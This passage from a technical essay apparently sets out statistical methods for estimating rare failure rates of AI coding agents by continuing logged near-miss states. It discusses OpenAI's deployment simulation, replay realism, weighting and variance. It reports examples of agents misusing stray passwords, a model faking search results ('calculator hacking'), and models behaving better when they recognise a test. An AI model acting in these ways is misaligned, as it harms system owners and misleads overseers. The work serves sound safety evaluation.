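Treating a refusal as the end of the session would have hidden two-fifths of the violations under the second gate. In another experiment, telling the agent about a gate changed how often the gate stopped it by 7 percentage points. So the evaluator should keep any mention of a monitor in the logged instructions unchanged when running continuations, and shouldn't add one if there was none.

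The actions of an engineer who stepped in are harder to reproduce. The evaluator can leave the engineer out and report how often the agent fails when no one intervenes, much as Waymo simulates what its self-driving cars would have done if the safety driver had not taken over. To model the engineer instead, the evaluator needs data on how often and how quickly people step in.

The 40 sessions don't include any that the monitor stopped before they met the entry rule. The resulting reach frequency is correct for the agent with its safeguards but too low for the agent alone. To correct it for the agent alone, the evaluator would have to continue those sessions from where they stopped and count how many reach a near-miss state.

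### OpenAI's deployment simulation

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, is the largest test so far of whether simulated continuations of real traffic can predict a model's failure rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave in ChatGPT. They used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

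The researchers picked user messages at random from the previous model's traffic, kept each conversation up to that message (the *prefix*), and had the new model write the next response. Another model graded the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. After the new model's release, the researchers used the same grader to measure the real rates.

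Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, the main test, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate.

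The high correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of a constant factor, so a method that always predicted a tenth of the true rate could still have a correlation of 1.

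Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than the previous model's rates on a standard measure of prediction error. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but slightly less accurate on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

The researchers also compared the simulation with forecasts from OpenAI's usual test set of difficult prompts. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but they don't treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The GPT-5.4 forecasts also weren't strictly made before release. OpenAI had registered a first set before release, then improved its simulation and replaced that set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

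The simulation did better in categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were more accurate than the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 such categories. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in harmful content, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

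### Where the forecast errors came from

The forecasts could be wrong because the replay differed from the real product, or because users sent different messages to the new model than to the old one. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own traffic. Write $r(X \to Y)$ for model $X$'s misbehaviour rate in replayed conversations from model $Y$'s traffic. GPT-5.2 was the previous model, so

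$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{\text{real rate}}$$

The first ratio compares the same model in the same replay system on two sets of prefixes, so it measures the effect of the prefixes. The second compares one model's replayed and real responses in its own traffic, which isolates the effect of the replay environment.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment accounts for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the responses with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

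An evaluator of the coding agent can run the same comparison by continuing a random sample of ordinary logged sessions with the model that produced them, then comparing how often some common behaviour occurs in the continuations and in the logs. Misuse of stray passwords is too rare to compare this way. The behaviour should still be similar to that failure, such as running commands with credentials, because agreement on something like typing errors would provide little reassurance.

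### Simulating the tools

A chat response often needs no tools, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and running them on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to measure. Williams and colleagues therefore tried having another language model generate the tools' outputs. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with the company's coding agent.

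To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a language model judge two versions of the end of a session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. With a basic tool simulator, the judge chose the simulated version as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services.

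At 50%, this judge does no better than guessing, but real and simulated sessions can still have different failure rates. Suppose 1% of real sessions contain a certain failure, simulated sessions never do, and the two are otherwise identical. Even a judge that knows this can use it only in the 1% of pairs where the failure appears. It has to guess in the other 99%, so it mistakes the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of all pairs. A simulator that never produced the failure could therefore get the same score as OpenAI's.

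The test also compared different models, since GPT-5.4 produced the real sessions and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more in most categories. In a more useful check, GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions, and its simulated misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about" within the error bars.

For near misses, the simulator has to accurately reproduce the problems the agent runs into. For example, if the simulator lets the coding agent's failing test pass, the agent no longer has a reason to use the password. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, which is one reason to give the simulator the original session. But doing so could also bias continuations towards the original outcome, so it is better to run commands in a real copy of the environment where possible and simulate only the outside services.

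### From OpenAI's study to the full product

OpenAI's study sampled prefixes uniformly from all traffic, while the method here starts only from near-miss states. Uniform sampling is like using an entry rule that every session meets at its first step, so rare failures hardly show up. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In the invented data, 2,000 runs from randomly chosen session starts would produce 0.04 failures on average, while 2,000 continuations from near-miss states produced 100. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, sampling the dangerous cases more heavily and then correcting for it.

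The study also regenerated only one response at a time. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't improve the forecasts much. But a coding agent may misuse a password many steps after finding it, so a single response would not be enough.

No published AI study appears to have computed the whole product for a rare failure from the logs of an agent in ordinary use. The closest is the gate experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The second gate would have refused a command in 2,929 of the 7,200 logged sessions, and 753 of those ended in a violation once continued. (In 92 of the sessions the refusal came at the last step, so the logged outcome stood.) Another 387 sessions had a violation without any refusal. In the notation used here, the sum is

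$$\underbrace{\frac{2{,}929}{7{,}200}\times\frac{753}{2{,}929}}_{\theta\;=\;10.5\%}+\underbrace{\frac{387}{7{,}200}}_{\theta_{\text{bypass}}\;=\;5.4\%}\approx 15.8\%$$

The live rate with the gate running was 16.5%. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes only from a sandbox where violations were common and the researchers had planned the snapshots in advance. In all four of their experiments with continuations, the live rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted. That is a small error when the rate is 16%, but if μ is 0.05, an error of 0.8 points would be about a sixth of the estimate.

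Other work covers one factor at a time. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) both estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, but not how often such prompts occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) multiplies conditional probabilities over increasingly severe responses to a set of prompts, rather than over logged agent states.

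*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that start from prepared states at each stage of a dangerous task to derive limits on the chance that an agent completes it. The limits assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches in real use than from the prepared ones, but the tests don't check this assumption. Starting from logged states largely avoids this problem if the evaluator can restore them accurately.

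### Continuing with a different model

A company often wants to know a new model's failure rate before it has any logs from that model. It can restore the old model's 40 near-miss states and let the new model continue from them, but this only estimates the new model's chance of failure from states the old model reached. The new model might read twice as many files and find twice as many passwords. If its average probability of failure from a near-miss state were still 0.05, its true failure rate would be 4 per 100,000, but an estimate based on how often the old model reached those states would still be 2 per 100,000.

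OpenAI found that using the previous model's prefixes caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4. The error may be larger for coding agents, because a coding agent's state depends mainly on what the agent has done, whereas users write much of a chat prefix. When Zhao and colleagues replayed 99 logged sessions with a newer model, it departed from the log in every one.

The new model also starts with the old one's notes and half-finished plans, which may change what it does next. To estimate how often the new model reaches near-miss states on its own, the company could run it from the start on copies of logged tasks. At the old model's rate, 10,000 such runs would reach only about four near-miss states, so the company may have to wait for the new model's own logs to get a precise estimate.

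Old logs can be misleading even if the model stays the same, because users and their tasks change, so the evaluator should use recent logs where possible. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. When they replaced recent traffic with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

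### Whether the model can tell it is in a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues studied whether GPT-5.2 recognises tests by comparing its real conversations, replayed conversations and some traditional tests. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from a test, and another monitor looked for reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

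| | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |
| Stated belief that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | up to 27% |

Replayed conversations were therefore much closer to real use than ordinary tests were. But most of this traffic was harmless chat, and each replay lasted for only one response. A coding agent that runs for hours has more chances to notice that the date is wrong or that the database is a copy. A password left in plain view may also look like a trap, but it would look that way in real use too. Suspicion biases the estimate only if its frequency differs between the replay and real use.

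The bias could be large. Suppose the agent recognises the replay in 30% of continuations and never misuses a password in those, while agents in real use never suspect a test. If recognition is equally likely in every state, the measured 0.05 corresponds to a true μ of 0.05/0.7, or 0.071, and the estimate should be 2.9 per 100,000 instead of 2. The evaluator can compare how often the agent mentions being in a test after the near-miss state in the continuations and in the original 40 sessions, although an agent may recognise a test without writing that down. Leaving out the continuations that mention a test isn't a safe correction, because the agent may have become suspicious in the states where it was most likely to fail.

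## Combining the two estimates when frequency and danger are linked

The product estimate includes an average over near-miss states, so it is correct only if that average weights each state correctly. The coding agent may find stray passwords mostly in neglected projects, and those may also be the projects where it has the most reason to use them. An evaluator who estimates the two factors separately can miss this link and get the wrong failure rate, even if each factor looks reasonable.

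### One score for each session

The right weights are easiest to derive from single sessions. Let $f_i$ be the share of continuations from near-miss state $i$ that failed. A session scores $f_i$ if it reached state $i$, and 0 if it never reached a near-miss state. The estimate of θ is the average score over all $N$ sessions.

In the invented data, 99,960 sessions score 0 because they never reached a near-miss state, and another 30 score 0 because none of their continuations failed. Eight sessions score 0.10 and two score 0.60. The scores add up to 2.0, so the average is 2 per 100,000 sessions.

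Before a session starts, its expected score is the chance that it reaches a near-miss state multiplied by the average failure probability of the states it might reach. If the simulation is accurate, this product equals θ, whether or not frequency and danger are linked.

Sessions without a near-miss state add nothing to the total, so the average score is the sum of the $K$ shares divided by $N$, the same form as the nuclear precursor programme's sum. It equals $K/N$ times the mean share only if the mean counts each state once, however many continuations the evaluator ran from it. (To estimate the total failure rate, the evaluator can also give a score of 1 to any session that failed without meeting the entry rule.)

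### Extra runs from dangerous states

With 50 continuations from every state, dividing all failures by all continuations gives the same 0.05 as averaging the 40 shares. Now suppose the evaluator wants a closer look at the two most dangerous states and runs 200 continuations from each, of which 120 fail. Their shares are still 0.60, so the average score is still 2 per 100,000. But dividing all failures by all continuations gives

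$$\frac{40+240}{1{,}900+400}=\frac{280}{2{,}300}\approx 0.122$$

and multiplying by 40/100,000 gives 4.9 per 100,000. The two states make up 5% of the states but now supply 17% of the runs. With enough extra runs from them, this estimate would approach 24 per 100,000, although nothing about the agent had changed. The mistake can also make an agent look safer. If the evaluator instead ran 200 continuations from each of the 30 states with no failures, and still saw none, the same division would give 0.6 per 100,000.

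The evaluator can base the number of runs on anything in the log up to the near-miss state, but not on the results of runs used to calculate the share that fail. Suppose a state's true failure probability is 0.10, and the evaluator runs one continuation and adds nine more only if the first one fails. Nine times in ten, the share is 0. Otherwise it averages 0.19, because the first run failed and the other nine add an average of 0.9 failures. The overall average is 0.019, less than a fifth of the true value. One solution is to use a first batch of runs only for planning, then run at least a few more from every state and calculate the shares from those.

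### Continuing only some of the states

Long continuations take a lot of compute, so the evaluator may want to run them only from states that look alarming. Suppose a reviewer reads each log up to the near-miss state and marks 10 of the 40 as alarming. These ten include both of the 0.60 states, four of the 0.10 states and four states from which no continuation would fail.

If the evaluator continues only these ten, their shares add up to 1.6 and average 0.16. Multiplying the average by 40/100,000 gives 6.4 per 100,000, more than three times the right answer. Assuming the other 30 states are harmless gives 1.6 per 100,000, which is too low because four of those states are not harmless.

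The evaluator can save runs without this bias by choosing states at random with known probabilities. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance of choosing state $i$. The corrected estimate divides each chosen state's share by that chance:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{chosen}}\frac{f_i}{\pi_i}$$

State $i$ enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $f_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so its average contribution is $f_i$, the same as if the evaluator had continued every state. This is called *inverse-probability weighting*.

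For example, the evaluator could continue all ten alarming states and a random 15 of the other 30. The alarming states have $\pi_i=1$ and the others have $\pi_i=1/2$, so each of the 15 counts double. If two of the 15 are 0.10 states, the total is 1.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.0, and the estimate is 2 per 100,000. A draw with one such state would give 1.8, and a draw with three would give 2.2. A plain average over the 25 chosen states would be 0.072, which would give an estimate of 2.9 per 100,000.

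The same weights can correct for some incomplete logs. If the company deleted a random half of its uneventful sessions, as in an earlier example, counting each remaining one twice brings $N$ back to about 100,000.

The method fails if some states have no chance of selection, and it works badly if the chance is tiny. Suppose the evaluator continues the ten alarming states and only one of the other 30, chosen at random. That one state then counts 30 times. If it is harmless, which happens 26 times in 30, the estimate is 1.6 per 100,000. Otherwise it is 4.6. The average over all possible draws is 2, but no single draw gives an estimate close to that.

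*Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on correcting noisy measurements with a checked sample, gives the same warning about small selection probabilities. It leaves open how to estimate those probabilities when experts picked the cases or people collected them opportunistically. An evaluator who asks an engineer to pick the interesting states has this problem, because there is no $\pi_i$ to divide by. It is better to have the engineer rate all the states, convert the ratings into selection probabilities, and have a computer draw the sample.

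### How Pinterest weights its samples

Pinterest estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that had been running for over a year. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain few of them. The company instead gives item $j$ a selection weight of

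$$w_j=C_j\,(s_j+\varepsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views that day, $s_j$ is a risk score from existing safety models, and ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance. The system draws items in proportion to these weights, a language model labels them, and the estimate divides by each item's chance of selection. Since the risk score affects only which items the system draws, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The reviewer's rating of the near-miss states would work the same way.

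To see how much precision uneven weights cost, Dobi and colleagues calculate an *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with 25 chosen states, it is

$$\frac{(10\times 1+15\times 2)^2}{10\times 1^2+15\times 2^2}=\frac{1{,}600}{70}\approx 23$$

so little is lost. In the example with 11 states, one of which counts 30 times, it is 1.8. This is only a rough guide, because it ignores how much the failure shares themselves vary. Dobi and colleagues favour risky items just enough to find the number of violations they need, as long as the effective sample size stays above a target. In their simulations the precision got sharply worse when they raised the risk score to a power above about 2.

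Weighting also magnifies grading errors. If an automatic grader wrongly reports a failure from one of the 15 less alarming states, the error counts twice. Pinterest therefore checks its labelling model on items drawn with the same selection probabilities, since error rates may differ on a convenient set of examples.

### Continuing only failed sessions

Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents only from runs that had failed. They took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and studied 47 failed runs from one agent and 60 from another. Using only failed runs suited their search for mistakes, but it would be a poor way to choose states for estimating a failure rate.

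Suppose the simulated shares in the invented data are the true probabilities, and the evaluator continues only sessions that originally failed. A state's chance of selection is then its own failure probability. Over many repetitions, the average failure probability of the selected states would be

$$\frac{\sum p_i^2}{\sum p_i}=\frac{8\times 0.01+2\times 0.36}{2.0}=0.4$$

Multiplying this by 40/100,000 gives 16 per 100,000, eight times the true rate. Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias but makes the continuations pointless. It divides each selected state's $p_i$ by the state's chance of selection, which is also $p_i$, so each selected state contributes 1 and the estimate is the number of logged failures divided by $N$.

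### Task types that affect both factors

A session's task can affect both its chance of reaching a near-miss state and its chance of failing from there. Write $R$ for the first probability and $Q$ for the second, given the task. The failure rate is the average of their product over sessions, and

$$\theta=E[RQ]=E[R]\,E[Q]+\text{Cov}(R,Q)$$

The *covariance* is positive if tasks with a high $R$ also tend to have a high $Q$. Multiplying the plain averages of $R$ and $Q$ leaves it out.

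Suppose the coding agent works equally often on old and new projects. Old projects contain more forgotten passwords, and their tests more often need data that only the production database holds. The following figures are separate from the invented data set, although they also give 40 near-miss states in 100,000 sessions:

| | Old projects | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 50,000 | 50,000 |
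| Reach frequency | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Expected near-miss states | 35 | 5 |
| Failure probability once there | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Expected failures | 2.45 | 0.05 |

The true rate is 2.5 per 100,000. Multiplying the average of the two reach frequencies (0.0004) by the average of the two failure probabilities (0.04) gives only 1.6 per 100,000. The difference of 0.9 per 100,000 is the covariance between reach frequency and failure probability, 0.0003 × 0.03.

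The 0.04 is wrong because it gives old and new projects equal weight, although old projects produce seven times as many near-miss states. Averaging over all 40 states gives 2.5/40, or 0.0625, and multiplying that by 40/100,000 gives 2.5 per 100,000. The per-session estimate is correct even if nobody notices that there are two kinds of project.

A company could easily make this mistake if it divided the work between two teams. One team counts near-miss states in the logs and reports 40 per 100,000. The other builds a balanced test set of 20 old projects and 20 new ones, and reports that the agent misuses a password 4% of the time. Both figures are correct, but multiplying them doesn't give the failure rate.

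How large the error is depends on how much the tasks differ:

$$\frac{E[RQ]}{E[R]\,E[Q]}=1+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_R}{E[R]}\,\frac{\sigma_Q}{E[Q]}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between $R$ and $Q$, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_Q$ are their standard deviations. In the example, ρ is 1 and each standard deviation is three-quarters of its mean, so the true rate is 1.56 times the product of the averages. This factor can be much larger if the danger is concentrated in a few tasks. If 1% of tasks account for all the near-miss states, and the agent would be dangerous only in those tasks, the true rate is 100 times the product of the averages.

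The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the agent sees most passwords during security reviews, where its instructions tell it never to use them. If we swap the two failure probabilities in the table, the true rate falls to 0.7 per 100,000, while the product of the averages is still 1.6.

### The argument about core damage frequency

Nuclear engineers have argued about the same covariance. *Core damage frequency* is a reactor's expected rate of severe core damage, usually given as a single number per year. US regulators require it before they license a reactor, and reported values can trigger inspections. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, question whether regulators should rely on it this much.

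Nuclear risk analysts start from an identity much like the one used here. If upsets occur at a plant at rate $\lambda$, and a share $p$ of them occur while the plant is in a condition that leads to core damage, the core damage rate is exactly $p\lambda$. This requires $p$ to be measured at the times when upsets occur. If the analyst uses an average that ignores those times, the product leaves out the covariance between the upset rate and the plant's condition.

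The earlier power-loss example shows the difference. There, the plant lost power once in ten years and the generators were out of order 1% of the time, which gave one accident in 1,000 reactor-years because the two were independent. Suppose instead that in the winter half of the year the plant loses power at a rate of 0.16 per year and the generators are out of order 1.6% of the time, while in summer the figures are 0.04 and 0.4%. The yearly averages are the same, but 80 of the 100 power losses expected in 1,000 reactor-years now happen in winter. The expected number of accidents is therefore 80 × 0.016 + 20 × 0.004 = 1.36, while an analyst who applies the 1% average to every power loss would still get 1.

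Wortman, Kee and Kannan argue informally that the covariance cannot be negative for a reactor, so leaving it out makes the plant look safer than it is. They also claim that there are no data to estimate it and no way to fix the problem. Only part of this argument applies to AI agents.

The same identity holds for agents. An arrival is a session entering a near-miss state, and the share to use is the average failure probability over the states that sessions actually entered. As before, the covariance is zero only if $R$ or $Q$ is the same for every session, or if the two are uncorrelated. There is little reason to expect either condition to hold for a coding agent, since messy projects could easily raise both $R$ and $Q$.

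The claim about missing data is much weaker for agents because an evaluator can rerun an agent from a saved state, which nobody can do with a reactor. The continuations automatically include the covariance. To estimate its size separately, the evaluator can get $R$ for each task type from the logs and $Q$ from the continuations. But with only five near-miss states from new projects, that estimate would be rough.

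The sign of the covariance doesn't carry over from reactors to agents either. Poor maintenance could cause both upsets and broken safety equipment at a reactor, and something similar could happen in old software projects, but the security reviews show how an agent's covariance could be negative. An evaluator who multiplies two plain averages may therefore get a result that is too low or too high, and can tell which only with data on both factors for each kind of task.

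Reporting a single number also hides where the risk is. The rate of 2.5 per 100,000 combines 4.9 for old projects with 0.1 for new ones, and a company that knew this could keep the agent away from old projects until it had removed the passwords.

### Dependence in Bayesian precursor analysis

Precursor analysts who couldn't observe the dependence had to model it. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data* (Bier and Yi, 1995) takes a Bayesian approach. The analyst starts with a *prior distribution*, which gives the plausibility of each possible value of an unknown failure probability before the analyst sees the data, and then updates that distribution once the data are in.

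Yi and Bier (1998), in *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis*, consider a safety system that may have to work in normal conditions or during an accident. Its failure probabilities in the two cases will usually differ, because the accident affects the system. But they are almost certainly correlated, because the same components have to work in both cases. The analyst therefore needs a joint prior for the two probabilities rather than a separate prior for each.

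Yi and Bier build the joint prior with a *copula*, a function that joins two separate distributions into one. If $F$ and $G$ are the cumulative distributions of the two failure probabilities $X$ and $Y$, then

$$P(X\le x,\;Y\le y)=C\big(F(x),\,G(y)\big)$$

The analyst can choose $F$ and $G$ first and then pick the copula $C$ to set how strongly the two failure probabilities move together. Suppose, for example, that each is equally likely to be high or low. If the copula makes them match 80% of the time, learning that the system is unreliable in normal conditions raises the chance that it is unreliable in an accident from 50% to 80%. If the analyst treats them as independent, that chance stays at 50% whatever the results of tests in normal conditions.

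Yi and Bier applied the method to hypothetical precursor data, which shows that the calculation is practical but not how strong the dependence is at real plants. If the data are sparse, the result will depend on the choice of copula.

An evaluator who can continue real logged states doesn't need a copula to calculate the product estimate. A copula might be useful if the company has many continuations from a test environment but few from the production system. The failure probabilities in the two settings would probably differ but be correlated, like those of the safety system, and the evaluator would have to justify the assumed correlation.

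### Invented states and borrowed frequencies

When a logged session enters a near-miss state, the circumstances that led it there are usually still present. The neglected project that contained the password also has the failing test and the vague instructions. If the agent happened to choose an aggressive plan early on, such as searching every folder it could open, that plan is still in the conversation. Continuations from an accurate copy keep all these links, including ones the evaluator has never thought of.

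Simulated continuations can still miss a link between frequency and danger if the link depends on something outside the saved state. For example, an impatient user might push the agent to search more widely, which leads it to the password, and then push it again when the test keeps failing. If the evaluator simulates the user's later messages, the simulated user should be as impatient as the real one.

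Invented states lose much more of the link between frequency and danger. A scenario writer who puts a password into a tidy sample project has separated it from the conditions in which real passwords turn up. The writer also decides how many scenarios of each kind to include, so the average failure probability depends on those choices. An evaluator can weight each invented state by how often similar states occur in the logs, but this restores the link only for the features used to match them. A company with suitable logs would usually do better to continue the logged states themselves.

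Taking the reach frequency from one period and the states from another causes a similar error. Suppose half the agent's work in March is on old projects, but only a fifth in June. In June, 100,000 sessions would produce 14 near-miss states from old projects and 8 from new ones, and the true failure rate would be 1.06 per 100,000. The average failure probability over these 22 states is 0.048. Multiplying that average by March's reach frequency of 40 per 100,000 gives an estimate of 1.9 per 100,000, which is too low for March, when the true rate was 2.5, and too high for June.

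### Adjusting for a new mix of tasks

A company often needs a failure rate for next month's work, and it may expect the tasks to change. If it has only the March logs, it can estimate the June rate by treating each class of task separately. Let $v_c$ be the share of future sessions in class $c$, $r_c$ the logged reach frequency in that class, and $\mu_c$ the average failure probability over its near-miss states. Then

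$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\sum_c v_c\,r_c\,\mu_c$$

For June this gives 0.2 × 0.0007 × 0.07 + 0.8 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1.06 per 100,000 sessions. Updating only the reach frequency gives an estimate that is too high. June's 22 near-miss states per 100,000 sessions multiplied by March's average of 0.0625 gives 1.4, because March's average gives old projects too much weight for June.

The same calculation works with the session scores. If $u_c$ is the share of logged sessions in class $c$, the evaluator multiplies each score by $v_c/u_c$ before averaging. A session on an old project gets a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and one on a new project gets $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. If the evaluator continued only a random selection of states, they must also divide each score by its selection probability.

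The formula assumes that only the mix of classes changes, and that $r_c$ and $\mu_c$ stay the same. This would be wrong if the company had cleaned the passwords out of its old projects in May, if it had switched to a new version of the model, or if the old projects in June were mostly payment systems and the agent behaved differently around those. Williams and colleagues similarly treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, which they say could change for reasons such as new applications, new tools and connectors, and seasonal patterns. They also caution that their results don't show that the forecasts would hold if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

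The classes should describe the task as it stood before the agent started work. "Sessions in which the agent opened more than 100 files" would be a poor class, because the agent's behaviour determines which sessions belong to it. The company also has to record the class of every session, which takes little work if it does so from the start. Pinterest stores enough about each item in a single daily sample to calculate separate rates by country, content age and the part of the site where people saw it.

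Narrower classes make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer states in each. In the example, four-fifths of June's sessions are on new projects, but the company has only five near-miss states from which to estimate their $\mu_c$. Estimation is even harder for a class that was rare in the old logs. Suppose the company has logged 1,000 sessions on mobile apps, none of which reached a near-miss state, and expects such work to make up a tenth of future sessions. By the 3/N rule, the reach frequency for mobile apps could still be as high as 0.003. If their near-miss states were as dangerous as the average one in March, mobile apps alone could add 0.1 × 0.003 × 0.0625, or 1.9 failures per 100,000 sessions, whereas the formula alone would estimate their contribution as zero.

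## How uncertain the product is, and how many continuations to run

If the company logged another 100,000 sessions of the same agent doing the same kind of work, it probably wouldn't find exactly 40 near-miss states, and the new states might be more or less dangerous. The product estimate would then differ from 2 per 100,000 by chance alone. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation, and the *variance* is the standard error squared. The *relative standard error* is the standard error divided by the failure rate, and the *relative variance* is the relative standard error squared. None of these includes biases such as simulator error.

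### Goodman's formula for a product

One approach is to work out how uncertain each factor is and then combine the two. In *On the Exact Variance of Products* (1960), the statistician Leo Goodman gave the exact rule for doing so. If the estimates $x$ and $y$ are independent, then

$$\text{Var}(xy)=E[x]^2\,\text{Var}(y)+E[y]^2\,\text{Var}(x)+\text{Var}(x)\,\text{Var}(y)$$

Dividing both sides by $E[x]^2E[y]^2$, and writing RV for relative variance, gives

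$$\text{RV}(xy)=\text{RV}(x)+\text{RV}(y)+\text{RV}(x)\,\text{RV}(y)\approx\text{RV}(x)+\text{RV}(y)$$

Goodman points out that the approximation is always slightly too low. Its accuracy depends on the sum $1/\text{RV}(x)+1/\text{RV}(y)$. If that sum is 100, the exact variance is 1% higher than the approximate one. In practice the evaluator has to put estimates into the exact formula, and should then subtract the last product instead of adding it, because the square of a noisy estimate of $E[x]$ is on average too high by $\text{Var}(x)$, and likewise for $y$.

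Both factors here are proportions, 40 out of 100,000 sessions and 100 out of 2,000 continuations. A proportion $p$ estimated from $n$ independent trials has a relative variance of $(1-p)/(np)$, so the approximation gives

$$\frac{1}{40}+\frac{0.95}{2{,}000\times 0.05}=0.025+0.0095=0.0345$$

The relative standard error would be the square root of this, about 0.19, so the company could report a rate of 2.0 ± 0.4 per 100,000. *ci.impt* (2025), the documentation of an R function by Ken Aho for products of two proportions, uses the same formula.

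The 0.19 is much too small because it was calculated as if the 2,000 continuations were independent trials, although they came from only 40 states. If the company had happened to log one more or one fewer 0.60 state, the estimate would have changed by 0.6 per 100,000.

### When the two factors are independent

Goodman's formula also requires the two estimates to be independent. They are independent if the evaluator counts near misses in one set of sessions and runs continuations from another, provided both sets contain the same kind of work. They are also independent if every state is equally dangerous and the evaluator fixes the total number of continuations in advance, because the number of near misses then does not affect the share of continuations that fail.

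*On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) shows that the simple formula also holds under a weaker condition, that the mean and variance of one factor do not depend on the value of the other. An evaluator can meet this condition by continuing from a fixed number of randomly chosen states, however many the logs contain.

When the evaluator continues every logged state, the average share has the same mean for any $K$, as long as sessions are independent, but its variance depends on $K$, since an average over 20 states is noisier than one over 60. The evaluator could make the two factors independent by counting near misses in one half of the logs and continuing states from the other half, but this roughly doubles the variance. It is better to keep all the data and use a formula that doesn't require independent factors.

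### The variance for continued logged states

The product estimate is the average of the session scores from the previous section ($f_i$ for a session that reached state $i$, and 0 for the rest). If sessions are independent, its variance is therefore the variance of one score divided by $N$.

Write $r$ for the true reach frequency. The mean score is $r\mu$. To find the mean squared score, start with a state whose true failure probability is $p_i$. With $m$ independent continuations, the share $f_i$ has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/m$, so the mean of $f_i^2$ is $p_i^2+p_i(1-p_i)/m$. Now average over states. The mean of $p_i^2$ is $\mu^2+\tau^2$. Write $v$ for the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$. Since a session reaches a near-miss state with probability $r$,

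$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\left[r\left(\mu^2+\tau^2+\frac{v}{m}\right)-r^2\mu^2\right]$$

Dividing by $\theta^2=r^2\mu^2$ gives the relative variance. If near misses are rare, we can ignore the last part, which contributes only $1/N$, and replace $Nr$ with $K$:

$$\text{RV}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left[1+\frac{\tau^2}{\mu^2}+\frac{v}{m\mu^2}\right]$$

The 1 in the brackets reflects random variation in how many sessions reach a near-miss state. The *between-state term*, $\tau^2/\mu^2$, reflects random variation in which states they reach, and is large if a few states account for most of the risk. The *continuation term*, $v/(m\mu^2)$, reflects random variation in how the simulated runs turn out. Only this term depends on $m$, so running more continuations cannot reduce the relative variance below $(1+\tau^2/\mu^2)/K$.

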